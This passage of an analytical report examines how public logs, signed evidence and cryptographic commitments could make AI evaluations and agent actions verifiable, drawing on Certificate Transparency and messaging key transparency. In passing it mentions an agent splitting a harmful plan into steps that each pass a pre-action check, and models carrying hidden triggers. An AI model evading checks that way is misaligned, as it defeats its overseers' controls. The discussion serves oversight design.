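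A developer could also register twenty plans and publish one result. Outsiders could count the other nineteen in a fully public registry, but falsify lets users publish only a hash and a date, which would make it hard to tell whose plans they were. *Portable Agent Qualification Statements for Consequential Actions* (Schrock, 2026) proposes tying an agent's qualification to its complete set of tests instead of a single result. Someone would still have to confirm that the set was complete.

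A test with a fixed pass mark can still be too easy. *Exploring pre-registration for predictive modeling* uses the example of predicting how often people will share a social media post. A model that predicts only whether a post will reach ten shares can be almost 100% accurate, because very few posts do. A model that predicts the number of shares explains only about 35% of the variation. A researcher could pre-register the easier task and pass honestly. An AI developer could likewise pre-register a refusal test made up of crude requests that any model would refuse.

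Evaluation researchers increasingly recommend pre-registration. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, sets out a protocol under which evaluators submit their plan to a time-stamped repository before collecting data. Two of its ten contributors work at the European Commission's AI Office. Reuel and colleagues' reporting framework also has a field for pre-registration, but they found it filled in for none of 635 benchmarks, according to *PRML*, a funding page on Manifund. PRML's developer also read 29 case studies from a Singapore government programme that asks participants to publish their pass marks, and found only three from which a reader could work out the rule separating good results from bad ones.

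The developer, who has a stake in showing that such a tool is needed, describes its adoption as close to zero. An assurance firm made the good objection that its contracts already fix the criteria before testing. A dated contract may be enough for a buyer who can see it, but a public receipt is more useful to people outside the contract, such as regulators and rival laboratories. The IETF lists an individual draft from September 2026 that would bring PRML into SCITT logs.

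### Requiring independent evidence before each action

All these methods check for problems after the event. *Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) argues for checking the facts before an agent acts. It gives the example of a doctor, who can think unsupervised but needs a verified patient record, a check for dangerous interactions and a valid licence to prescribe a controlled drug, each from a separate authority. An AI agent could likewise plan freely but be unable to carry out high-risk actions by itself.

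In Salfeld-Nebgen's design, an agent that wants to prescribe a drug would go through four steps:

1. It declares the action to a central service, the hub, which returns a random identifier and a list of the evidence required.
2. It asks an independent source for each piece of evidence. Each source signs its answer together with the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent cannot reuse the answer for another patient or keep it for months.
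3. The hub checks the signatures, identifiers and expiry times, and applies a fixed rule. If any evidence is missing, it refuses.
4. If the rule allows the action, the hub carries it out or gives the agent a narrow, signed permission to do so. It logs the decision with the evidence.

This makes it harder to leave actions out of the records, because any action that must pass through the hub is logged there. The protection covers only actions the organisation has designated high-risk, and only if the hub is the only route to them. An operator that gave another agent direct access to the prescribing system could bypass both the check and the log. Salfeld-Nebgen also concedes that an agent could break a harmful plan into steps that each pass the check.

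Signatures from separate organisations can rest on the same evidence. Suppose a patient takes a blood thinner that is missing from the hospital's medication list. The records service signs that the patient's file is in order. The interaction service checks the newly prescribed drug against the same list, finds no conflict and signs too. The licensing authority correctly confirms the doctor's licence. The hub then has three valid signatures from honest organisations, and it approves a dangerous prescription because of a single omission in the medication list.

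If such lists omit a drug for 1% of patients, a second service reading the same list leaves the risk at 1%. A pharmacy's own dispensing records might also miss the drug 1% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the chance that both sources miss it is:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

Salfeld-Nebgen acknowledges that the design depends on the sources being honest and independent, but the hub checks only whose key signed each answer. It would help if every signed answer named the database behind it, so that the hub could count databases as well as signatures. The design also assigns each fact to a single source, so if only one condition for an action is false, one corrupt or mistaken source is enough to let the action through, however many others sign. For the most dangerous actions, the rule should therefore require two unrelated sources for each critical fact.

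AI evaluations have the same weakness. A regulator might require reports from three laboratories before a model's release. If all three rely on the developer for access, the developer could give them a safer version than the one it plans to sell, and their reports could be honest but wrong about the version customers get.

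## Can public logs keep up with the volume of AI activity?

Sampling a log, or matching it against a bank's list, only works if somebody can afford to run the log and outsiders can afford to read it. A log could easily handle laboratory reports, since all 100,000 evaluation results that Reuel and colleagues collected would fit on a laptop. Logging the actions of AI agents is harder because they may take billions of them. The best evidence on public logs of that size comes from Certificate Transparency, the system of logs for website certificates, which dates from 2013 and now takes in thousands of entries a second.

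### The DigiNotar breach

Certification authorities check who controls a web address and sign its certificate. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, and any of them can sign for any address. In June 2011, attackers broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch authority, and had it issue hundreds of false certificates. Some were used to intercept the connections of Gmail users in Iran, according to IPng Networks. Encryption Consulting (2026) notes that one certificate covered every subdomain of google.com. Google could not have looked that certificate up, because there was no public record of what authorities had signed.

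Google responded with Certificate Transparency, and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published the design in June 2013 as RFC 6962. It works as follows:

1. The authority sends a draft of the certificate, called a precertificate, to several logs.
2. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which is a promise to add the entry within a set time, usually 24 hours.
3. The authority puts the timestamps into the final certificate.
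4. The browser rejects any certificate that lacks them.

Browsers took years to adopt the last step. Chrome applied it to a small premium class of certificates in 2015 and to most public certificates in 2018, and Firefox followed on desktop computers in February 2025. Chrome requires two timestamps for a certificate valid for less than 180 days and three for a longer one.

Public certificate logs are nearly complete because the main browsers reject certificates that aren't logged. A bank could apply the same pressure to AI agents by refusing any payment that arrived without a receipt from a log. This would not work for actions that involve no outside party.

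The rule also makes certificate authorities dependent on the logs. *Waiting for Static CT Logs* (Ristić, 2025) calls this "terrifying", because an authority that cannot collect enough timestamps cannot issue certificates. This dependence had not caused a global failure by September 2025, but five organisations ran the logs that held most of the world's certificates. A bank that required receipts would need to accept them from several independent logs, or one broken log could stop every agent's payments.

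### From 5,000 certificates a day to ten million

*What's the load on a CT log?*, a March 2014 message to an IETF mailing list, estimated that there were about 5,000 new certificates a day, or 0.06 a second, and called this "Clearly a trivial load". By late 2025, Let's Encrypt, a non-profit authority that issues free certificates automatically, was often issuing ten million a day, according to ISRG's *10 years* (2025). That is 2,000 times the 2014 estimate for the whole web.

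One of the larger logs, Nimbus2026, held 5.51 billion entries in July 2026 and was growing by 610,214 an hour, or about 170 a second, according to its operator, Cloudflare. Cloudflare also monitors other organisations' logs. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Cloudflare recorded about 18 billion entries across all of them between July and September 2026, or roughly 2,260 a second.

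These figures are for log entries, which far outnumber certificates because each certificate goes into at least two logs and many authorities log both the draft and the final version. Let's Encrypt's certificates produced 9.23 billion entries in the quarter, or 100 million a day. If it was still issuing about ten million certificates a day, each one produced around ten entries.

The total also depends on how many of the logged entries Cloudflare reads. It rose by about a third in a year, but entries for final certificates stayed at about 9.6 billion. *SSL Certificate Statistics Q3 2026* attributes the rise to Cloudflare picking up more of the drafts that authorities were already logging. If so, one of the biggest readers of these logs had been missing billions of publicly available entries.

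The load will keep growing. By March 2029, the maximum lifetime of a certificate will fall to 47 days, so websites will have to renew their certificates more often. Ristić expects the number of certificates to at least double.

### Why the first design strained

Let's Encrypt also runs logs, and kept its first ones in a relational database. Aas (2025), in *End of Life Plan for RFC 6962 Certificate Transparency Logs*, explains why it retired them.

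Let's Encrypt's log databases grew too large, even after it split the log into yearly parts, called shards, each with its own database, and then into half-yearly ones. A shard reached 7 to 10 terabytes, and one test log failed when its database hit a limit of 16 tebibytes (about 17.6 terabytes). The annual cloud bill for the logs was "approaching seven figures", and such costs discouraged other organisations from running logs.

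Readers overloaded the databases too. The logs were created to expose false certificates, but a monitor has to download every entry to find them all, and several monitors doing this at once could overwhelm a log. Operators responded by limiting how fast anyone could read, which kept the logs running but delayed the discovery of false certificates.

Aas reports that several important logs also missed their promised 24-hour deadline for adding entries. A log could issue a timestamp immediately and add the entry later, so an overloaded log could fall behind while the certificates were already in use. Browsers can stop trusting a log that misses the deadline, which leaves certificate authorities with fewer logs to choose from and puts more load on the rest.

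An AI log that issued receipts before adding reports would have the same weakness. A hospital with such a receipt would have the operator's promise to add a report to the log, but no proof that the operator had done so.

### Replacing the database with files

The newer design, by Valsorda with Let's Encrypt and others, stores the log as ordinary files called tiles. Each tile holds 256 entries, or 256 hashes from one level of the Merkle tree. Because the log only grows, a full tile never changes, so any web server or cache can serve it. In the old design, the server had to look up or calculate an answer to each request. Proofs differed for every certificate, so caching them saved little work.

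With tiles, readers assemble their own proofs. In a log of about a billion entries, a proof contains 30 hashes. Each tile covers eight levels of the tree, so the reader downloads four tiles, about 27 kilobytes, and computes the 30 hashes from them. That is 28 times as much data as the hashes alone, but the operator does no calculation, and a reader who checks many entries can reuse the upper tiles.

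Under the new design, a log also no longer promises to add a submission to the tree later. It returns a timestamp only after it has added the batch containing that submission. On Tuscolo, a log that Valsorda's company Geomys runs, 99% of submissions finished within 1.04 seconds.

One machine can handle all the writes to a Certificate Transparency (CT) log. Let's Encrypt's *Introducing Sunlight, a CT implementation built for scalability* notes that certificate authorities already send certificates to several logs and switch to another if one is down, so each log can be simple and occasionally fail. Browser makers ask for 99% availability over three months, which allows almost 22 hours of downtime.

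Valsorda (2025), in *The Tuscolo Static CT log*, put Tuscolo's cost at £7,760 ($10,350) a year. The server cost £5,250, and hosting and support cost £500 a month. If Geomys spreads the price of the server over three years, that comes to:

£5,250 / 3 + 12 × £500 = £7,750

Even this machine was larger than the log needed. In April 2026, the log was using two processor cores and 300 megabytes of memory (Valsorda, 2026, *Public Geomys Tuscolo stats*). In June, it took up 314 gibibytes of disk and sent out 400 to 800 megabits a second, compared with the one to two gigabits a second that operators of older logs had reported. According to Valsorda's *You Should Run a Certificate Transparency Log*, the new design cut bandwidth by almost 80%.

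Let's Encrypt tested the design for a year before adopting it. McPherrin's *Reflections on a Year of Sunlight* reports that a single server comfortably handled the writing for each of three trial logs. McPherrin expected the production logs to cost more than Valsorda's but far less than the old ones. Let's Encrypt closed its old logs to new entries in December 2025.

### MerkleMap's objection

MerkleMap, a service that searches the certificate logs, refused to support the new design. MerkleMap's *Static Certificate Transparency* disputes the cost argument with Amazon's list price for database storage, $0.115 per gigabyte a month. Two half-year shards of 10 terabytes would cost:

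20,000 × $0.115 × 12 = $27,600 a year

MerkleMap estimates that the whole database should cost at most $200,000 a year on Amazon's cloud and less than $20,000 on dedicated machines. It says it keeps more than 18 billion certificates in one unsharded database for far less than $1 million. It suspects that most of Let's Encrypt's bill was for sending data out, which Aas never mentions. It also complains that Aas did not disclose that Amazon, which sells the file storage Let's Encrypt recommends, is a major sponsor.

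Some of this criticism is misplaced. Aas blames the cost on the use of a relational database, which needs disk space and also powerful machines to answer readers. Let's Encrypt had thanked Amazon for supporting its logs when it introduced the new software. The design does not tie anyone to Amazon, since Tuscolo runs on its own server. But Aas gives no breakdown of the bill, and MerkleMap is right that nobody can check the claim without one.

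The two headline figures are a poor measure of what tiles save, because Let's Encrypt's bill covered several logs in a commercial cloud, while Valsorda's covers one log on one machine in a London data centre. Leaving the cloud may account for much of the hundredfold difference. *New rfc6962 implementation* (Barre, 2025) also suggests that tiles may not explain all of it. Barre, who opposed parts of the new design on the mailing lists, kept the old interface but replaced the relational database with another kind of storage. In rough tests on eight virtual processors, this version took more than 10,000 entries a second, so the old interface was evidently not what limited writing. The drop in bandwidth is better evidence for tiles, since every extra monitor adds to bandwidth costs.

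MerkleMap also objects that tiled logs cannot look up an entry by its hash. Under the old design, someone with a certificate could send its hash and get back a proof. Now they need the entry's position, which the new timestamps include. For AI records, this would make little difference to a hospital with a receipt, but a patient with only a copy of a record would have to search the whole log or ask a monitor to do it.

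The last complaint, made by MerkleMap, is that the design went through without IETF review because of Chrome's market position. When Barre made a similar point in the discussion of Tuscolo, Rob Stradling replied that the IETF route had already failed once. The second version of Certificate Transparency was due in December 2015 but came out in December 2021, when the first version was too well established to replace.

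As McPherrin warned, the format change meant that a monitor would see only part of the system unless it updated its software. Chrome therefore at first required every certificate to appear in at least one old-style log. After many major monitors had adapted, DeBlasio (2025), in *Discussion*, proposed on behalf of the Chrome team to drop this rule. MerkleMap says that it will ignore any log running Sunlight, Valsorda's software, even if MerkleMap later supports tiles, partly because Sunlight accepts a file of 32 blank characters as the secret from which it derives its keys. People who rely on MerkleMap alone will therefore not see certificates that appear only in those logs.

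### Twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1

Cloudflare runs a free service at 1.1.1.1, used by millions of devices, that translates website names into the numerical addresses computers use. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that the Croatian certificate authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1 without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Anyone who held the private key to one of these certificates and could intercept traffic could have impersonated the service to a device that trusted Fina. Microsoft's software trusted Fina by default, but Chrome, Firefox, Android and Apple's systems did not.

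Fina had put the certificates in the public logs. The first dated from 18 February 2024. The first public mention that Cloudflare found came 561 days later, in a post on the forum Hacker News on 1 September 2025. Cloudflare misjudged two private reports, received on 2 and 3 September, and its engineers began to investigate only after a message to a public mailing list later on 3 September. The same day, *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025) listed three certificates that were still valid. Fina had already revoked the other nine, some within two minutes of issuing them.

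Cloudflare should have been the first to notice. It runs logs itself, and its monitoring service warns customers about unexpected certificates. It gives three reasons for the failure:

- Its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses such as 1.1.1.1.
- It filtered the alerts too little, and its many names produced more of them than staff could review.
- Because of all this noise, it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains.

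Fina said it had issued the certificates for internal tests and destroyed the keys. Cloudflare could not verify this but found no sign that anyone had misused the certificates.

Cloudflare calls the discovery lucky. Browsers require certificates to be logged, but most of the software that contacts services like 1.1.1.1 does not, so these certificates would have worked even if Fina had not logged them. In June 2026, Chrome began requiring authorities to log every website certificate before issuing it, according to Encryption Consulting. The rule applies only to authorities that Chrome trusts, which did not include Fina.

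By the next day, readers of Zhang's report had found more Fina certificates that had been public all along, including one for 2.2.2.2, an address belonging to Oracle, and others for private network addresses and for names with spaces in them.

Anyone could read the entries, but only Cloudflare could be certain that it had not ordered those twelve certificates. Records of AI agents' actions would have the same problem. A stranger can see that an agent paid a supplier $900, but only the account's owner knows whether the agent had permission. Publishing the entry helps if the owner gets an alert about it and isn't receiving thousands of others.

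### A billion agent actions a day

Suppose that AI agents take a billion loggable actions a day, and that each record is 2 kilobytes long, about a page of text. Then:

10^9 / 86,400 ≈ 11,600 records a second

10^9 × 32 bytes = 32 gigabytes of hashes a day

10^9 × 2,000 bytes = 2 terabytes of records a day

Growth of 2 terabytes a day is about 68 times the rate of Nimbus2026 and five times that of all the certificate logs Cloudflare monitors combined. At that rate, the old database that failed at 16 tebibytes would have filled up in nine days.

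Public logs could accept this volume of records. IPng Networks tested two programs for tiled logs on an old 20-core server. Sunlight levelled off at 4,400 to 4,800 entries a second, and Google's TesseraCT at 12,000. Real logs were receiving about 250 a second at the time. Transparency.dev's *Tessera v1.0 is here* reports more than 10,000 a second on a local file system and 5,000 on Google's cloud for the library underneath TesseraCT.

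One TesseraCT server could therefore just keep up with the average, but not with a busy hour. If activity peaked at three times the average, or about 35,000 records a second, ten logs could share it at 3,500 each, a rate either program handled on that server. Sending every record to two logs, as is done with certificates, would take twenty logs. At Tuscolo's price, those would cost about $207,000 a year, excluding extra storage and bandwidth.

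The logs would also have to store about 366 terabytes to keep six months of records, the minimum the EU AI Act sets for high-risk systems. Split across ten logs, that is about 37 terabytes each, more than Tuscolo's disks could hold. Storing one copy of all 366 terabytes would cost about $42,000 a month at the database price MerkleMap quotes, though plain files cost considerably less.

Waiting for a receipt would be a problem for some actions. In IPng Networks' tests, 99% of submissions to Sunlight finished within about 0.2 seconds under light load and 1.9 seconds near its limit. A bank could wait that long before releasing a payment. If an agent opened 5,000 files during a task and waited one second for each receipt, the waits would add up to 83 minutes, so its operator would probably register those actions afterwards, in batches.

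### The cost of reading everything

To copy every record, a monitor would have to download 2 terabytes a day, or a continuous 185 megabits a second. Valsorda's $10,350 budget for Tuscolo includes about 160 terabytes of traffic a month, enough to serve fewer than three such monitors. Ten monitors would need 1.85 gigabits a second in total, and each would have to store 730 terabytes for every year of records it kept.

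Operators of certificate logs already disagree about who should bear this cost. Tuscolo began by limiting readers who gave no contact address to 75 requests a second in total. Andrew Ayer objected that both RFC 6962 and Chrome's policy forbid conditions on reading a log. Barre added that a dishonest operator could use the contact address to show one monitor a different tree. Ben Cartwright-Cox, whose company hosts the server, replied that such an operator could identify readers by their network address anyway. Valsorda dropped a second limit, on reading tiles that were not yet full, but kept this first one. The operator of an AI log with far heavier traffic would have a stronger reason to restrict readers, and might also have something to hide, so the rules on access would need to be set before the log is created.

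Attention would probably run out before bandwidth. If software flagged just one action in 10,000 as suspicious, people would have 100,000 alerts a day to review. At five minutes each:

100,000 × 5 / 60 ≈ 8,300 hours a day

That is full-time work for more than 1,000 people. A language model could sort the alerts first, but it would lack information about which payments an account's owner had authorised. The alerts would have to go to the owners, as they do with certificates, and Cloudflare's experience suggests that many owners would switch them off.

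### What monitors lose when operators publish only checkpoints

Operators could instead keep the records themselves and publish only checkpoints. Publishing one every ten seconds would produce 8,640 a day, each covering about 116,000 new actions. If each checkpoint took up 1 kilobyte, a generous estimate that leaves room for several witnesses' signatures, the total would be 8.6 megabytes a day instead of 2 terabytes. IPng tested its staging witness at 600 requests a second. If many companies ran their own logs, a witness working at that rate could follow 6,000 of them, with each log publishing a checkpoint every ten seconds.

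A third choice is to publish the hash of every record.

| What the operator publishes | New data a day | What an outsider can do unaided | What an outsider cannot do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every record | 2 TB | Search for a name, count refusals, look for patterns | Find actions that nobody logged |
| Every record's hash | 32 GB | Confirm that a record already in hand is in the log | Read or search the other records |
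| Checkpoints only | 8.6 MB | Check a record that comes with a receipt | Find any record without asking the operator |

With checkpoints alone, the operator still cannot rewrite old entries unnoticed, and an auditor can ask for a random sample. Three hundred records with their inclusion proofs come to less than a megabyte. If the operator fails to produce one of them, the auditor knows something is wrong. But the auditor needs a legal right to ask, and somebody has to make sure the operator keeps the records.

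The greater loss is that outsiders could no longer search the entries for mistakes. People with no connection to Fina or Cloudflare found the twelve certificates by searching public entries, and others then found Fina's further mistakes the same way. If the authority had published only checkpoints, they would have had nothing to search. Random samples would not solve this, because a daily sample of 300 would have a three in ten million chance of including a particular payment.

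Victims would also lose the ability to search the log themselves. With full publication, a customer could find every action taken in their name, but so could anyone else. Valsorda hopes that verifiable indexes, which are still a proposal for certificate logs, will mean fewer monitors need to download everything. A similar index for agent logs could let customers fetch only the relevant entries and check that the operator had left none out.

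Bundling would preserve more than bare checkpoints do. An operator could collect all the actions in one task into a small Merkle tree and register only its root. If a task had 100 actions on average, a billion actions a day would produce ten million entries, or 116 a second, which is less than Nimbus2026 already receives. A supplier who dealt with the agent could get a proof linking its own order to the public checkpoint through the task's root. But the operator could still change or drop any action in the bundle until it registered the root, so it would need to register partial bundles during tasks that ran for days.

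The choice can differ by type of record. Framework versions, evaluation results and incident reports are few enough that volume is no obstacle to publishing them. For routine agent actions, bundles and checkpoints are the realistic option. Payments, contracts and other actions that Emirdag calls material could go in full to an independent custodian, with an alert to the person affected. If these made up 1% of the total, the custodian would receive 20 gigabytes a day, and an ordinary hard disk could hold months of records.

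## How can records be checked without exposing secrets or personal data?

Outsiders found Fina's certificates because the logs published every entry in full. A log that published AI records in full would expose patients' notes, unreleased test questions and unpatched security flaws.

### Who hides what from whom

Both sides of an AI evaluation have secrets, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) explain in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. A developer wants to protect its weights, its training data and the details of its safeguards, since people could use those details to get round the safeguards. A testing laboratory wants to keep its questions, and sometimes its scoring method, from the developer.

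Write P for what a party wants to keep private and R for what it requires from the other side. Bucknall and colleagues define a mutual privacy problem as one where both of these overlaps contain something:

P(developer) ∩ R(laboratory)

P(laboratory) ∩ R(developer)

For example, the laboratory may need a version of the model without safeguards, to measure the worst it can do, while the developer may want to see the questions its model failed. The double-blind pilot with Gemini protected such secrets during the test, but the record of a test must not reveal them afterwards. The record may also contain other people's secrets, such as patients' notes, or answers that would help someone build a weapon.

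### What bare entries give away

Publishing only hashes hides the text of the records but not their number or timing. Anthropic uses its Claude models to find security flaws in open-source software and gives maintainers time to repair a flaw before describing it in public. In the meantime, Anthropic (2026) publishes a ledger of hashes, one for each flaw it has reported or plans to report. On 2 November 2026, the ledger had 7,349 entries, and the newest showed only a hash and a date.

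Readers could still learn a good deal from it. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 projects and knew of 629 repairs, so more than 4,400 reported flaws might still be open to attack. The other 2,260 or so entries had either been withdrawn or not yet been reported. Anthropic chose to publish these totals, but anyone could have counted the entries.

A log of evaluations could also leak names, because a SCITT envelope contains the names of the laboratory and the model even if the laboratory submits only a hash of its report. Birkholz and colleagues warn that metadata could also reveal the order in which a company built, signed and uploaded its products. If a laboratory known for biological-weapons tests registered three entries about an unannounced model in one week, a rival could infer that the model exists and might suspect that it had failed the first test.

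The laboratory could use an identifier that reveals nothing about the model, as Bucknall and colleagues suggest, and publish the product name at release. It could also register all its entries on one fixed day a month. That would hide when individual tests took place but make late entries harder to spot.

### Why a hash needs a salt

A hash can't be reversed, but if a record has few enough possible values, a reader can hash each one and see which matches. A record that contains only "pass" or "fail" takes at most two guesses. A score between 0.0% and 100.0% has 1,001 possible values. A ten-digit phone number has ten billion, which a computer making a billion guesses a second could try in ten seconds.

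The remedy is a salt, a long random number that goes into the hash along with the record. To commit to a message m, the laboratory picks a random 256-bit salt s and publishes:

c = H(s || m)

An outsider would now also have to guess the salt, which has 2^256 possible values. When the laboratory later reveals s and m, anyone can recompute c. The laboratory cannot switch from "fail" to "pass", because it would need to find a second salt that gives the same hash.

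The salt must have a fixed length. Otherwise, a laboratory that had committed to a failure rate of "34%" could later claim that the 3 was the last digit of the salt and the rate was "4%". Each record also needs its own salt, because revealing a shared salt would expose the other records to guessing.

### Revealing one field of a report

Selective disclosure means proving some fields of a record while hiding the rest. Suppose the laboratory's report on a refusal test has eight fields:

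1. the model's identifier
2. the date of the test and the laboratory's level of access to the model
3. the pass mark, which is 475 refusals out of 500
4. the result, "pass" or "fail"
5. the mark for each question, labelled by subject
6. the questions
7. the model's answers
8. the names of the people who graded the answers

The laboratory hashes each field with a different salt and combines the eight hashes in a Merkle tree, as a log does with its records. It then signs and registers the root. To reveal field 3, it hands over the pass mark, the salt for that field, and an inclusion proof of h4, h12 and h5678.

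Without salts in the fields, this proof would leak the result. It includes h4, the hash of field 4, so a reader entitled to see only the pass mark could hash "pass" and "fail" and see which one matched h4.

A developer could show customers only the flattering fields. If every report had to follow the same public list of fields, customers would at least know which ones they hadn't received.

### Encryption and proofs about hidden fields

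Some readers need to see the hidden text. The laboratory can encrypt fields 5 to 8 with separate keys and give each reader only the keys for the fields they may read. If every copy of a key is later destroyed, that field becomes unreadable. But a copy of the key may survive in a backup, and anyone who saved the encrypted text could read it if somebody broke the encryption years later. It is therefore safer to keep the encrypted text in the laboratory's own storage and put only the signed root in the log.

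The laboratory could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that the hidden marks in field 5 include at least 475 refusals, without revealing any individual mark. This should take much less computation than proving which model produced an answer, because counting 500 marks is far simpler than running a model. However, the proof establishes only the count, and a laboratory could produce the same proof from invented marks.

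### What each reader can check

The laboratory could divide the report among its readers like this:

| Reader | Receives | Can check | Has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Fields 1 to 4 and the zero-knowledge proof | That the laboratory signed these fields and its hidden marks reach the pass mark | The laboratory's questions and grading |
| Hospital or developer | Fields 1 to 5 | The total, and which subjects the failures were in | The laboratory's questions and grading |
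| Auditor | Fields 1 to 7 and access to the model | Whether a sample of answers got the right marks, and whether a repeat gives a similar result | That the developer supplied the model it sells |
| Regulator | All eight fields | Everything the auditor can, and who did the grading | The same, unless it can require hardware attestation |

Birkholz and colleagues expect some auditors to need access to both the log and the systems around it. An auditor with only the log could confirm that the log contained the root, but could not regrade any answers.

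Field 2 records how much access the evaluator had, because that limits what a test can find. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels. With black-box access, an evaluator sees only prompts and outputs. Grey-box access adds some of the model's internal workings. "De facto white-box" access lets the evaluator run any analysis without copying the weights, and white-box access is complete. An evaluator with some access to a model's internals might find a hidden trigger for bad behaviour that a black-box test would miss, so a "pass" can mean different things at different levels.

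### Key transparency in messaging apps

WhatsApp, which had 3.5 billion active accounts in early 2025, already runs a log that outsiders can check without seeing who is in it. When Joe sends Alice an encrypted message, his phone gets her public key from WhatsApp's server. A compromised server could supply an attacker's key instead, letting the attacker read the message. Joe and Alice can rule this out by comparing codes in person, but they would have to repeat this whenever one of them reinstalled the app.

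Key transparency requires a provider to record every key it hands out in a Merkle tree. WhatsApp (2023) says it adds new keys every five minutes and signs the tree's new root. When Joe opens Alice's contact details, his phone receives a proof that the key it holds for her is in the tree. The phone also checks Joe's own key.

WhatsApp sets each entry's position in the tree with a verifiable random function, which combines the user's phone number with a secret key. If it arranged the tree by phone number, or by plain hashes of phone numbers, outsiders could work out who its users were. The function's output looks random but comes with a proof that it is correct. Joe knows Alice's number, so his phone can use the proof to confirm that the server looked in the right place. A stranger with a copy of the tree cannot calculate where a guessed number would be, because that requires the secret key.

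Cloudflare has been WhatsApp's outside auditor since September 2024. Meunier and Galicer describe its two checks in *Cloudflare helps verify the security of end-to-end encrypted messages*. Like a witness, Cloudflare signs and dates only one root for each numbered version of the tree. It also checks that WhatsApp made only permitted changes to the previous version. It sees hashes but no phone numbers or keys. WhatsApp publishes the proofs, so anyone can repeat the second check.

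The method also works at high volume. Meta's *Key transparency comes to Messenger* (2025) reports that Messenger's tree gains hundreds of thousands of keys about every two minutes. At 200,000 each time, it would gain 144 million a day, roughly ten times the growth of the certificate log Nimbus2026.

In WhatsApp's 2023 design, the phone checks only WhatsApp's own signature on the root. Signal launched a stricter version in August 2026. According to Trail of Bits (2026), the app requires signatures from three auditors, run by Trail of Bits, Cloudflare and Signal itself. The app warns the user if the server cannot show that all three endorsed its tree in the past seven days. A malicious server could therefore keep up a split view for at most a week, unless all three auditors helped it.

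The Next Web's *Cloudflare and Trail of Bits now audit* points out that Cloudflare now audits both apps, which concentrates a lot of trust in one company. *Aegon* (Hafezi, Shirzad and colleagues, 2026) proposes a design in which users' own devices could do the auditing.

Auditors cannot tell whether a key belongs to Alice, so they would sign the new tree even if a malicious server had added a false key, provided it was added in the proper way. Alice's app therefore checks her own entry regularly, as *Introducing Automatic Key Verification* explains (Yen, 2026). Joe also has to check her entry again later, because an attacker could insert a false key and then restore the real one.

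A log of AI decisions could borrow this design. Patients could look up entries about their own care and dispute false ones, while strangers with a copy of the log would learn nothing about those patients. The operator would also have to protect its other services. *Hey there! You are using WhatsApp* (2025) describes how outsiders could discover accounts on a large scale by submitting phone numbers to the feature that finds a user's contacts.

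### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right to have their personal data erased in many situations, but a transparency log is designed to expose deletions. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together Europe's data protection authorities, addressed this conflict in *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026), issued as a draft in April 2025 and in final form on 7 July 2026. The guidelines are about blockchains, but GDPR rights apply whatever the technology, so a witnessed log faces the same problem.

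The EDPB treats encrypted personal data, and even salted hashes of personal data, as personal data. An organisation must therefore be able to delete enough material outside the ledger that nobody could reasonably identify the person from what remains. The EDPB does not accept technical impossibility as an excuse, and it does not automatically accept a blockchain's lifetime as the retention period.

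| What the ledger holds | What remains after deletion elsewhere | EDPB's view |
|---|---|---|
| Plain text | All of it | Strongly discouraged |
| Unsalted hash | A value that anyone can test guesses against | Generally not enough protection on a public blockchain |
| Encrypted text | Unreadable text, if no key survives | Still personal data, and the encryption will eventually become obsolete |
| Salted or keyed hash | A value that nobody should be able to link to the data | Can work if the salt or key was strong and never leaked |
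| Perfectly hiding commitment | A value that reveals nothing | Useless for recovering or recognising the data |

The guidelines are somewhat inconsistent. One paragraph recommends keyed hashes for proving that a document existed, while another advises against recording hashed personal data at all. A perfectly hiding commitment is the safest choice under both paragraphs.

An ordinary salted hash doesn't quite qualify, because a computer with unlimited power could test every salt. A Pedersen commitment, a standard alternative, does. It uses two public numbers, g and h, a random number r, and arithmetic that keeps only the remainder after division by a large prime:

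C = g^m × h^r

For any other message, some value of r gives the same C. Once the laboratory has deleted m and r, C fits every possible message equally well, so no amount of computing power can reveal the right one. However, anyone who knew the number x for which h = g^x could calculate a new r and pass off a false message as the original. The people who set up the system must therefore choose h so that nobody knows x.

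The laboratory could store the graders' names, which are in field 8 of its report, outside the log and commit to them with a Pedersen commitment. When the retention period ended, it would delete the names and the commitment's random number but keep the field's hash, h8, so that readers could still check the other seven fields. The answers in field 7 would need the same treatment if they contained personal data. Names and account numbers should also stay out of the envelope, because the EDPB counts metadata as personal data if it can identify someone.

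When a user deletes their account, WhatsApp overwrites the stored data with a fixed value, called a tombstone, but leaves the original hash in the tree. WhatsApp could presumably still use its secret key and the phone number to work out the entry's position and see that the number once had an account. On the EDPB's reasoning, that trace might remain personal data for as long as WhatsApp kept the key.

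Deletion can also destroy evidence. A developer might use an erasure request as an excuse to discard a salt that investigators need. Legislators can prevent this by setting a minimum retention period. The EDPB cites EU anti-money-laundering rules, which require firms to keep identity and transaction data for at least five years. Correcting a mistake is easier, because the EDPB accepts that it is sometimes enough to add a later entry that cancels the first.

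Caglayan Aksoy, Aksoy and Cantisani, academics who responded to the draft, objected that it might require the deletion of an entire blockchain and did not reflect how blockchains work. Under the final version, an entire blockchain might still have to be deleted if its designers made no provision for deletion. In its report on the consultation, the EDPB (2026) rejected the view that immutability overrides the GDPR. It added zero-knowledge proofs to its list of helpful techniques but declined to recognise any cryptographic method as fully compliant. Even an organisation that used perfectly hiding commitments would still have to assess its own design.

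### Proofs that nobody can interpret

A developer with something to hide could also benefit from secrecy. It could publish thousands of hashes and a proof that an unnamed model had passed an unpublished test, and the public would learn almost nothing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch* criticised Anthropic's claim to have found thousands of severe flaws for relying on just 198 manual reviews. Publishing hashes of the findings could not have settled that dispute, because a hash doesn't show whether a finding is correct.

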